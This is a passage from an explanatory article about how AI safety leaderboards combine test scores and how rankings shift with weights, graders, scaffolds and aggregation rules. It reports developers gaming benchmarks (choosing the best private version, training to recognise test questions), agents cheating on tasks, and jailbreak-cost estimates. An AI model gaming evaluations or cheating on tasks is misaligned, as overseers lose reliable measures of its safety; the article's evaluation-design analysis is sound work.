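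Changing the setup had far larger effects than the published reweightings. Gemma4-31b scored from 31 to 89 percent across setups. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one setup, and eight reached the top three. Mixtral-8x7b, which placed 11th under the standard setup, came first under another.

Two of the four winning models took first place in 24 of the 26 setups, with median leads of about 180 and 100 questions. The other two won one setup each, by one question and by three. The choice of how to read the answer also disrupted the rankings more than the option order or the prompt wording did. That choice doesn't arise when a grader reads a model's full written reply, as in AIR-Bench or FORTRESS, so safety leaderboards built on such tests may be less exposed, though they depend on the grader instead.

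In two of the benchmarks above, changing the grading reordered models at least as much as reweighting did. When Cao and colleagues replaced FinTrace's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two pairs of models changed places, while no reweighting had reversed more than one. NFTBench uses fixed rules instead of a judge and rejects any reply that isn't in exactly the right format. Accepting replies in nearly the right format, and letting the models continue from there, reversed three of its 105 pairs, as many as the more disruptive of its two reweightings. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained nine successes from this change and rose to third.

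### Changing the scaffold

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, tracks its progress and turns its replies into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks to measure how much rankings depend on the scaffold. They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores into parts due to models, tasks, scaffolds and their combinations. A reliability of 1 means the ranking would be the same under new conditions of the same kind, and a reliability near 0 means the ranking would be mostly chance.

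Rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, had a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, compared with only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. A company that buys a finished agent can therefore rely on these benchmarks much more than a developer who plans to put the model into a different scaffold. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because most of the uncertainty comes from having tried so few scaffolds.

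Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds agree about the same models on the same tasks. The estimates, which can be read as correlations between the two sets of scores, ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks. If the scores are normally distributed, the arccos rule used earlier for two sets of weights applies here too. At a correlation of 0.852, the two scaffolds would rank about 18 percent of pairs of models in opposite order. At 0.151, they would do so for 45 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from two unrelated rankings.

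| What changes | Ranking | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in the authors' own checks | The four benchmarks above | up to 1% to 7% |
| Weights, with every task counted once | NFTBench | 11% |
| Weights, with one test dropped or tripled | Risk Index | up to 10% |
| Judge model | FinTrace | 3% |
| Strictness about the format of replies | NFTBench | 3% |
| One group of related tasks removed | NFTBench | up to 4% |
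| Scaffold | Agent benchmarks | about 18% to 45% |

The scaffold figures are estimates from a statistical model, while the others are counts. The estimates are also rough, because most of the data came from nine benchmarks that were each run with only two or three scaffolds. Some benchmarks are less sensitive to the scaffold. Lau and colleagues ran two models in three scaffolds each. Claude Opus 4.6's score varied by 0.3 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.2, and GPT-5.2 stayed ahead in all three. But 2.2 points is more than five times the gap between third and fourth place in their ranking, so a different scaffold could easily have changed the ranking as much as any of their reweightings did.

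For safety leaderboards, this matters most where the tests involve agents. A scaffold can add or remove defences against the attacks in the Risk Index's Agent Red Teaming test. For an organisation that plans to run the model in its own scaffold, the effect of that scaffold probably matters more than whether the test counts for 17 or 25 percent. The organisation can measure this effect by testing the system it plans to use.

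### University rankings

University rankings have had this kind of scrutiny for longer, and from people who did not produce them. In *Rickety Numbers* (2011), Michaela Saisana, Béatrice d'Hombres and Andrea Saltelli repeatedly recalculated two well-known world rankings, one from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and one from the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. They changed the weights together with other choices, such as how to put the indicators on a common scale and how to combine them. They judged that neither ranking supported firm conclusions about the position of individual universities.

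This result is much less reassuring than those benchmark authors have published about their own rankings. Some of the difference must come from the method, since Saisana and her colleagues varied several choices at once, while most of the AI checks varied one at a time. Some may come from the subject, because AI models in a single table often differ more in general ability than the leading universities do. It also matters who picks the alternatives. Wang and colleagues had sound reasons for making questions to the user count for a third of the score, and people with sound reasons for a weight are unlikely to think of changing it, whereas an outside auditor would probably have varied that weight first.

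## How developers can exploit known weights

A reweighting check holds scores fixed, but developers can change their models' scores once they know what a leaderboard counts. They can use the published tests and weights to find the improvements that would raise a model's rank with the least effort, which may not be the ones that make it safer.

### What an improvement is worth

Suppose a test has a weight of w, and a developer can raise its model's score on that test by d points at a cost of c. The return on that work is

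gain in the composite per unit of cost = w × d / c

With five equally weighted tests, raising one score from 60 to 90 adds 30/5, or 6 points, to the composite, even if nothing else about the model improves. On the Risk Index, which has six tests, a 30-point improvement on one test adds 5 points. In the May 2026 standings of eight models, four of the seven gaps between neighbours are smaller than 5 points.

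Costs matter as much as weights. The following figures are invented, for three of five tests that each count for 20 percent:

| Test | Score now | Attainable score | Gain in composite | Weeks of work | Gain per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmless requests | 85 | 95 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 | 90 | 6.0 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Honesty under pressure | 70 | 80 | 2.0 | 20 | 0.1 |

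A developer with limited time would work down the table and might never reach honesty. Doubling the weight on honesty to 40 percent, with 15 percent on each of the other tests, would not change this order, because a week of work on honesty would still add only 0.2 points, against 0.38 for jailbreaks. Organisers who raise the weight of a neglected test may therefore change the ranking without leading developers to do any more work on the problem. The effort needed to raise a score also varies between companies. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers that differ in how well they turn resources into capabilities, and such developers can choose different targets under the same weights.

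Effective weights are a poor guide to these incentives because they reflect the differences that already exist between models. Machiavelli, the test of deception in text games, has an effective weight of only 4 percent on the Risk Index. But if xAI cut Grok 4.3's score from 53.7 to 20, the model's average would improve by 5.6 points, enough to pass GPT-5.5. Standardising the scores would make lowering the Machiavelli score even more attractive, because at the current spreads one point on it would count as much as almost six points on the virology test.

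Responding to a leaderboard in this way isn't necessarily cheating. GPT-5.5 would tie for first place on the Risk Index if its virology score fell from 84 to 39. The leaderboard would have done some good if OpenAI achieved that by making the model refuse hazardous virology questions in general, but if the model had only learned to recognise the test's questions, its score would improve and the danger would remain. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) draw a similar line between training on the test data, which they call wrongful, and training on the test task, which means using knowledge of what a test involves. They don't consider the second malpractice, but it still distorts comparisons because one model may have had more of this training than another.

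### Work that no test measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the same problem in employment. In its model, an employer pays a worker a fixed sum plus a weighted sum of performance measures. The worker divides effort among several tasks to maximize pay minus the personal cost of the effort. In the main version, that cost depends only on total effort, so stronger rewards for one task draw effort away from the others. A task that nobody can measure has a weight of zero.

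Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some teachers cheated, including one in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract, even when good measures exist for some tasks. The case for rewarding a task gets weaker as the tasks that compete with it get harder to measure.

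For AI developers, the unmeasured tasks might include investigating incidents or studying failures that no benchmark covers yet. A leaderboard that scores refusal rates could draw staff away from that work. But the analogy has limits. Leaderboard organisers can't switch to a fixed wage, because the reward comes from customers, investors and the press. A company can also hire more people, and some safety work helps on several tests at once. The theory predicts the most harm where the same few specialists do both the measured and the unmeasured work.

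### How many tests it takes to reach first place

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a leaderboard as an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Each test ranks the models. Training a model on a test is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up the ballot while leaving the others in the same order. A leaderboard's robustness against a particular model is the smallest number of tests the developer must train that model on to put it first.

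When the leaderboard uses a plain mean and every test takes the same effort to improve on, a developer can calculate the fewest tests its model must improve on to catch the leader. The total gain needed is the model's deficit in the mean multiplied by the number of tests. The developer then adds up the attainable gains on each test, largest first, until they cover that total. Claude Opus 4.7 leads the seven models with complete Risk Index results, and the table shows how many of the six tests each rival would need to improve on to catch it.

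| Model | Tests needed if training gives a perfect score | Tests needed if training halves the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1 | 3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 6 |

Lower scores are safer on this index. Even the last-placed model could reach first place with perfect scores on half of the six tests. If training only halved each score, Mistral Large would need to train for all six tests to reach first.

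Gordienko and colleagues made the calculation for two much larger suites. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, with results for 22 models, and BIG-Bench Hard has 24 reasoning tasks, with results for 4,507 models. They compared the mean with the median score, pairwise majority (a model must match or beat each rival on at least half the tests), and mean win rate (the share of models that a model matches or beats on each test, averaged across tests).

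| Rule | MMLU, median number of subjects out of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard, median number of tasks out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest to exploit because it limits what a developer can gain from one test. Under the mean, a jump from 20 to 100 on a single subject counts for 80 points, which can make up for small deficits on many other subjects. Under mean win rate, the same jump counts only for the number of other models it overtakes. The difference is small on the Risk Index, which has few models and tests. Mean win rate would put GPT-5.5 first instead of Claude, and GLM, DeepSeek and Mistral would each need one more perfect score than they do under the mean.

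These medians describe a typical model, and most models in a large table are far from the top. The developers with the most to gain already have models near the top, so they need to train on fewer tests. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could take or keep first place under the mean by training on five subjects or fewer, but only the existing leader could do so under mean win rate.

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tests to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size unless P equals NP, which is an open question. This offers little practical protection because it concerns the worst case. The researchers found exact answers for both suites with standard optimisation software, and a safety leaderboard with six tests has only 64 possible sets, which a developer could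 check by hand.

Their assumptions favour the developer: training raises the score on a chosen test to 100 percent, never lowers the score on any other test, and provokes no response from rivals. Both suites also measure capability, and safety tests could be easier or harder to exploit. They may be easier because a model can do very well on a test of harmful requests by refusing everything on the subject, while law exams have no such shortcut. But refusing everything lowers the score on a test of over-refusal, which could make exploitation harder if the leaderboard includes such a test and gives it enough weight.

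### Can the competition settle down?

Developers respond to their rivals, and *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models what happens when they do. Each developer has a model of some true quality and chooses how much effort to spend on training for the benchmark. More effort raises the score, with diminishing returns. A developer's payoff is a reward that depends on its rank, minus a penalty for its effort. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no developer could do better by changing only its own effort.

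Chen and colleagues prove that the only possible stable outcome is one in which nobody trains for the benchmark, so the models rank by true quality. This outcome exists only if no developer can overtake the one directly above for less than the higher place is worth. Suppose instead that company A has the better model, first place is worth 10 more than second, and company B can overtake by spending 3. B does so, A spends a little to get back in front, and B spends more. Once overtaking would cost B more than 10, B gives up. A then stops spending because it no longer needs to, which makes it worthwhile for B to spend 3 again.

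This race is more likely when scores are close, because overtaking takes little effort, and when a particular rank brings large rewards. If only the top three models get attention, the pressure is concentrated on the border between third and fourth place. *Gaperon* (2025) presents a related model that adds the risk of being caught and the damage that training on test data can do to an AI model's general ability. In that model, the competition can instead settle, with either no developers using test data or all of them using it to the same degree. In the second case, no developer gains an advantage, but all of them risk being caught and weakening their models' general ability.

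As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose training every model on the same small amount of benchmark data before scoring it, so that extra preparation by the developer adds little. They tested this on five sizes of Qwen2.5 models, using a common-sense reasoning benchmark. Without the shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking, while after 3,000 shared steps it would take about 385,000. They got the second figure by extending curves fitted to only 3,000 steps, so it is better read as "far too many" than as a precise estimate.

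This remedy suits safety leaderboards less well. A hospital wants to know how the model it can buy responds to a dangerous request, and a model that the organisers have trained to refuse such requests is a different product. Organisers would also need developers' permission to train closed models. When quality has several dimensions, Chen and colleagues take the benchmark's weights as given and define true quality as the weighted sum, so even a perfectly stable ranking can give too little weight to honesty.

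### Arguing for favourable weights

Developers can also try to change the weights instead of the scores. Grok 4.3 scores 48.6 points lower than GPT-5.5 on resisting attacks on agents and 40.1 points higher on withholding virology help. Each percentage point of weight moved from the first test to the second narrows the gap between the two models' overall scores by 0.89 points. Moving 5.4 percentage points would put Grok in second place. xAI would have to raise Grok's score on a single test by 29 points to get the same result through training.

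Changing the weights does not change any model, whereas training for a test can at least make a model better at something. A favourable weight is also harder to call dishonest, because a company that does well on virology may sincerely believe that biological weapons are the greatest danger, and no measurement can show that its preferred weight is wrong. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that control over benchmarks brings power over how the public understands AI progress, which gives companies a reason to seek that control.

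"Benefit of the doubt" scoring, a method from research on country rankings, takes this self-interest to its limit by giving each model the weights that suit it best. For every possible set of weights, the method divides the model's composite by the highest composite that any model gets with those weights. The model's score is the largest of these ratios. A score of 1 means that at least one set of weights puts the model first or joint first.

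On the HELM AIR scores examined earlier, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both get 1. Qwen3 235B does best with all the weight on Legal and Rights, where its 0.88 is 93 percent of the leaders' 0.95, so it gets 0.93. Counting the models that score 1 shows how many developers could advertise a first place by choosing their own weights:

| Leaderboard | Models compared | Models that could claim first place |
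|---|---|---|
| HELM AIR, November 2025 | 8 | 2 |
| Risk Index, May 2026 | 7 | 3 |
| FORTRESS, public prompts | 26 | 6 |

The three on the Risk Index are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. If every test had to keep at least 10 percent of the weight, only Claude could come first.

Letting each developer choose its own weights helps answer complaints, because a developer whose model still scores poorly can't blame the organisers' priorities. But it is a bad way to rank models for safety, because each developer can give no weight to its model's worst failure. It would also be the easiest rule to exploit, since a perfect score on one test would guarantee at least a tie for first place.

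### Why targeted training makes weights matter more

Weights matter little when tests are strongly correlated, but developers weaken those correlations when they train for particular tests. Suppose five tests correlate at 0.6 because generally safer models do better on all of them, and developers then prepare for the tests, with gains that vary across models as much as the original scores do. If the gains on one test are unrelated to the gains on the others, the correlation halves to 0.3. If each developer has a fixed budget, so that more work on one test leaves less for the rest, the correlation falls to about 0.18. By the agreement formula, raising one test's weight from 20 to 40 percent would reverse about 11 percent of model pairs at a correlation of 0.18, compared with 5 percent at 0.6.

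Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) provide evidence in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that uneven preparation has this effect. They ranked 61 models on 24 capability benchmarks. Kendall's tau between the rankings on two benchmarks averaged 0.52 for the models as released, and 0.76 after they gave every model the same training for each benchmark. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The study covered only models with at most 14 billion parameters. The extra training may also have removed some real differences between the models, so uneven preparation may not explain the whole increase.

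A leaderboard's early results can therefore give false reassurance about its weights. An organiser might find at launch that the ranking hardly changes under other weights, and publish the formula with confidence. If the leaderboard becomes influential and developers start to train for the tests that are easiest to improve on, the ranking could fail the same check two years later. Organisers should repeat the check whenever they add a new generation of models.

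### What developers did on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of leaderboard gaming comes from Chatbot Arena, which has no test weights. Users write a prompt, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site calculates ratings from the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

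Choosing the best of many results raises a rating even when the versions are identical, because every rating is partly luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that much error, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score roughly 20 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality, so the gain from choosing among them is larger. Two versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the advantage, but they report it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

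Companies with more model versions on Arena also collected more prompts and votes, which they could use for training. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on a test that closely follows Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the change had limited benefit on other tasks. Narrow improvements like this weaken correlations between tests.

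Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena and had complained to Arena's organisers about unequal treatment. The researchers disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's good faith. They recommend that Arena publish every result permanently and limit each company to a stated number of private versions at a time, such as three.

Rankings based on votes have other weaknesses. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) shows that adding ten copies of a well-chosen model can lift another model by up to 15 places, though one to seven is more typical. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) studies a correction that relies on each company to rank its own models, and finds that companies sometimes have a reason to misreport that ranking.

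On a safety leaderboard with public tests, a developer can do what Meta did without the organisers' help. It can privately run the tests on dozens of versions of a model, calculate each composite score with the published weights, and release the version that scores highest. A rule against withdrawing results would not stop this, because the organisers would see only that version.

### Private tests and their costs

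Keeping the prompts secret prevents developers from training on them or choosing a model version by its score on them, but it doesn't hide which subjects the test covers. A developer who knows that virology counts for a sixth of the score can still train its model to refuse virology questions. The model then has to refuse questions it hasn't seen, which is closer to what the organisers want.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, go further and propose keeping developers uncertain about which tasks will count. They prove that a fixed, published set of tasks can't encourage work on anything outside it. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a hidden pool, the developer's best strategy is to do well on average across every task it thinks might be in the pool. Those tasks can cover dangers the developer knows about and the evaluator doesn't. But the incentive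 depends on what developers expect the pool to contain. If they expect the evaluator to test only chatbots, they will still neglect agents.

Hiding only the weights of known tests would probably achieve less. Truong and colleagues mention earlier economic research on employers who withhold the weights on performance measures. But if a developer wants the highest expected composite and thinks each of five tests will count for a fifth on average, a 30-point gain on one test is worth 6 points in expectation, the same as with published equal weights. Secret weights would change behaviour mainly if the developer wanted to avoid the risk of a very bad result.

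Random tests also make scores noisier. Suppose a model's scores on a pool of 60 tasks have a standard deviation of 15 points. A score based on one randomly drawn task has a typical error of 15 points, and an average over ten has a typical error of 4.4. Drawing more tasks reduces the noise but reveals more of the pool, and over repeated rounds developers learn what the evaluator tends to ask. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators must keep adding new kinds of tasks, not just new questions of the same kind.

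Test prompts can be hard to keep secret even for one round. Evaluators usually test closed models through the developer's own service, so the developer receives every prompt. Singh and colleagues point out that companies on Arena collect prompts this way. Contracts can forbid developers from using this data, but outsiders would struggle to detect a breach.

Keeping prompts secret also makes outside scrutiny harder. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their methods. If the organisers publish every component score, an auditor can still look for dominance, compute switching weights and recalculate the ranking. But the auditor can't see whether the questions are sensible, redraw prompts to estimate sampling error, or check whether the grader misreads one developer's refusals. Publishing some of the prompts would help auditors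 assess the questions and the grader. Separate scores for public and private prompts would also expose a model that does suspiciously well on the public ones.

Esposito and Zhang recommend secret questions with open procedures and independent governance. A safety leaderboard could publish its weights, grading rules and component scores, and give an auditor with no stake in the ranking access to the prompts and responses. Someone would have to keep paying for new questions, since used ones lose their value and good replacements require scarce experts. Esposito and Zhang argue that private test makers will spend too little on this because most of the benefit goes to other people.

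## Choosing a way to combine scores and reporting it

Besides choosing weights, a publisher has to decide how much a good score on one test can make up for a bad score on another. The four models below are invented. Scores are out of 100, and higher is safer.

| Model | Refusing weapons help | Honesty | Avoiding insults | Avoiding stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 40 | 85 | 98 | 96 |
| U | 95 | 55 | 75 | 78 |
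| V | 78 | 76 | 80 | 79 |
| X | 79 | 30 | 99 | 97 |

No model dominates another, so the order depends on the rule. Each of the four comes first, alone or tied, under at least one of these:

| Rule | T | U | V | X | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 79.8 | 75.8 | 78.3 | 76.3 | T |
| Expert weights, half on weapons | 66.5 | 82.2 | 78.2 | 77.2 | U |
| First principal component | 1.8 | -1.7 | -0.9 | 0.9 | T |
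| Geometric mean | 75.2 | 74.4 | 78.2 | 69.1 | V |
| Distance from the ideal | 69.0 | 71.9 | 78.2 | 63.4 | V |
| Worst score | 40 | 55 | 76 | 30 | V |
| Mean win rate | 58% | 33% | 42% | 67% | X |
| Pass mark of 50 on every test | fail | pass | pass | fail | U and V |
| No composite | – | – | – | – | nobody |

### Weighted sums

With equal weights, T ranks above V even though it scores 38 points lower on refusing to help with weapons, because it scores 44 points higher on the other three tests combined. This ranking makes sense only if a point of politeness matters as much as a point of weapons refusal.

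The expert weights in the table give weapons half the total and the other tests a sixth each, so a point on weapons is worth three on any other test. A panel asked only how "important" each test is may not realise that it has set this exchange rate. A better question is how many points on honesty the panel would give up for one point on weapons. Even then, another panel could give a very different answer.

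Principal component analysis calculates the weights from the scores, so nobody has to choose each one. The first component captures the most variation between models, so it favours tests that agree with each other. Here the tests of insults and stereotypes have a correlation of 0.99, and both correlate negatively with the weapons test. The weights on the standardised scores are 0.60 for insults, 0.59 for stereotypes, 0.07 for honesty and -0.53 for weapons. The negative weight rewards T for being the easiest model to get weapons help from. Squaring the weights would remove the minus sign, but honesty would then count for less than half a percent of the total.

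Four models are too few for a principal component analysis, but the same problem would probably arise with real data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89 with each other and at about -0.7 with a test of over-refusal. Weights from the first component would therefore very likely penalise models for answering harmless questions. A single factor explained only 47 percent of the variation across the eight benchmarks, and the paper concludes that no single safety ability can summarise them. Principal components are useful for finding tests that duplicate each other, but using them to set weights gives those tests more influence on the combined score.

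### Limiting how far strengths offset weaknesses

For four tests, the geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the scores. It treats equal percentage changes as equally valuable, so a point is worth more on a test where the model is weak. For T, a point on weapons is worth about two and a half times as much as a point on insults. V wins because its scores are even. A model that scores zero on any test gets a total of zero, however small the harm on that test. If a publisher applies the geometric mean to failure rates, where lower is safer, one test with no failures gives the model a perfect total of zero.

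Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, ranked 26 models by how close they come to an ideal point. They combined a safety score, x, with a capability score, y, both running from 0 to 1:

score = 1 - √(((1 - x)² + (1 - y)²) / 2)

Suppose one model scores 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for capability, and another scores 0.69 for both. The plain average ranks the first model higher, by 0.70 to 0.69, but the distance formula ranks the second higher, by 0.69 to 0.64. Under the distance formula, the gain from raising a score slightly is proportional to how far that score is from 1, so the first model gains five times as much from a small improvement in safety as from an equal improvement in capability.

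Li and colleagues wanted to encourage developers to improve both safety and capability, but a gain in capability can still offset a loss in safety. If a model's safety falls from 0.70 to 0.65 while its capability rises from 0.70 to 0.80, its score rises from 0.70 to about 0.71. For dangerous requests, the score should not rise in this case, since a more capable model that refuses less often can do more harm. The formula also doesn't correct for imbalance within the safety score, which draws on 57 datasets. The top-ranked model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did well on most of them but poorly on a test of whether users can extract its hidden instructions.

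Under the worst-score rule, a high score on one test can't make up for a low score on another. ThinkHazard!, a disaster-planning tool for checking the natural hazards at a project site, uses a similar rule. It gives a region the highest hazard level found in any of its districts. GFDRR's *hazard classification* page calls this "intentionally conservative" because it guards against underestimating the danger when someone selects a large area. But it also makes a large region look dangerous if a single district is. Similarly, adding a test to a leaderboard can lower a model's worst score but never raise it.

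In the Risk Index standings of May 2026, ranking the seven models with complete results by their worst score gives the published order, except that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large tie at 100 even though their averages are nine points apart. Ranking this way also means comparing Claude Opus 4.7's 56.0 for deception in text games with GPT-5.5's 84.0 on virology questions, as though equal scores on the two tests meant equal danger.

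### What it costs an attacker

Judging a model by its weakest point makes most sense when an attacker can choose where to attack. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a leaderboard around this idea in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models against combinations of known jailbreak techniques in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one area, and they estimate what an attacker using their toolkit would spend to find one by random search.

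| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (1,000 tried) | Universal jailbreaks, guided by experts (500 tried) | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that Grok's weakest area, cyber, cost only $24 to break. It also describes the $58 attack as working in every area, but the technical report requires success in only one. Other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not the order of the models.

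Dollars give the five areas a common unit without anyone having to choose weights, and readers who have never seen the tests can understand them. But they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not how much harm it would do, so a jailbreak for explosives counts the same in the overall figure as one for biological weapons. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks that experts found in biology fell from ten to none, while the other four areas stayed about as vulnerable or got worse. Someone who fears a pandemic most would consider the change in biology a large improvement, but the overall cost doesn't show it.

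### How a newcomer can reverse two models

Mean win rate counts every win over a rival equally, whatever the test or margin. In the table of invented models, X wins partly because it leads T by one point on both insults and stereotypes, and its very low honesty score lowers its win rate no more than a narrow last place would. Gordienko and colleagues found this rule the hardest to rig by training on tests, but it has a weakness that a plain mean of raw scores avoids.

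Suppose a leaderboard has five tests and two models, Y and Z. A third model then joins:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order on tests 1, 2 and 3 | Y, Z | Y, Z, newcomer |
| Order on tests 4 and 5 | Z, Y | Z, newcomer, Y |
| Y's win rate | 60% | 60% |
| Z's win rate | 40% | 70% |
| Newcomer's win rate | – | 20% |

Y still beats all its rivals on three tests and none on the other two, so its win rate stays at 60 percent. Z used to beat no rivals on the first three tests but now beats one of two, so its win rate is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/5, or 70 percent. Z takes first place although neither model has changed and Y still beats Z on three of the five tests. The company that makes Z could cause this by entering a suitably weak model.

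Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, trace the problem to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections. Applied to benchmarks, the theorem shows that no rule that uses only the order on each test can meet all of these conditions when there are at least three tests and three models:

- no single test dictates the overall ranking;
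- a model that beats another on every test also beats it overall;
- the order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two;
- the rule works for every possible pattern of rankings.

Mean win rate fails the third condition. Ranking each pair of models by a majority of tests meets it, but can produce a cycle. If three tests rank three models ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tests to one. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines when a rule can meet the first three conditions if it doesn't have to handle every pattern of rankings. The theorem doesn't cover averages of raw scores, because they use the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. Using those gaps means assuming that a point on one test is comparable with a point on another.

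### Diverse tests make less stable rankings

Arrow's theorem doesn't establish how often problems occur, so Zhang and Hardt measured this on 18 existing benchmarks, most of which test capability. They call a benchmark diverse if its tests rank the models differently, and sensitive if changes that shouldn't matter can alter the overall ranking.

For the seven benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change was to replace some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks every gap between models on that test by the same proportion without changing their order. In an average, halving the gaps on a test has the same effect as halving its weight, so the experiment is in effect a search for the most disruptive set of weights. The search could cut a test's weight to a hundredth of its original value or less.

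More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and sensitivity. On GLUE, a set of nine similar language tests, the worst change in weights reversed the order of 11 percent of model pairs. On the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard, it reversed 54 percent. When no test could lose more than half its weight, it still reversed 13 percent. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of diversity because the analysis included only the top 100 of that leaderboard's thousands of models, and selecting strong models lowers the correlations between tests.

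For the eleven benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and looked for weaker models that would reorder them if added. The link with diversity was less strong here, with a correlation of 0.61. On more than half of these benchmarks, though, adding the right weaker models could move a top model by at least half the length of the list.

These are worst cases found by computer search, and an ordinary update would usually change the ranking less. They still matter to a safety leaderboard, which needs diverse tests because it covers many kinds of harm. An organiser could make the ranking perfectly stable by copying one test a hundred times, but would learn nothing about the other harms. The free software package *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024) measures both diversity and sensitivity, so organisers can report how unstable their ranking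 is instead of choosing tests that make it look stable.

### Pass marks and separate results

With a pass mark, all scores above the line count the same, and no other score can make up for one below it. In the table of invented models, U and V pass at 50, but only V passes at 60. The rule suits a buyer who needs to exclude unacceptable models, but it doesn't distinguish a model one point below the line from one 40 points below.

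FAR.AI uses a pass mark alongside its costs. Its Minimal Standard requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds tested can reliably get help with weapons or cyberattacks. Because other companies already use all the defences needed, failing shows that a developer has neglected something it could have done. Passing shows much less, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that the leaderboard doesn't certify any model as secure. The result also depends on the 75 percent threshold, since a jailbreak that works on 74 percent of requests doesn't count as universal.

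A pass mark based on other models can also be too low if those models are all unsafe. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade on its AILuminate test means that a system presents no more risk than a reference set of models available today. A developer could earn that grade in a year when every available model was easy to misuse.

Publishing no composite leaves every trade-off to the reader. Gray Swan does this in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, and for some comparisons nothing is lost:

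| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards, and the third gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated. Lower is safer. Astra dominates Sol, and Sol dominates Neon, so any positive weights on these three hazards give the same order. Reporting the hazards separately also shows gaps in coverage. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on chemical misuse but only 20 on cheating, so a composite of the three hazards could rank at most 20 models.

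When no model dominates, readers still have to choose. Many will sort by one column, which gives that hazard all the weight. Others will form a rough impression of 17 benchmarks, using weights they couldn't state and nobody can check.

### Should severe harms count for more?

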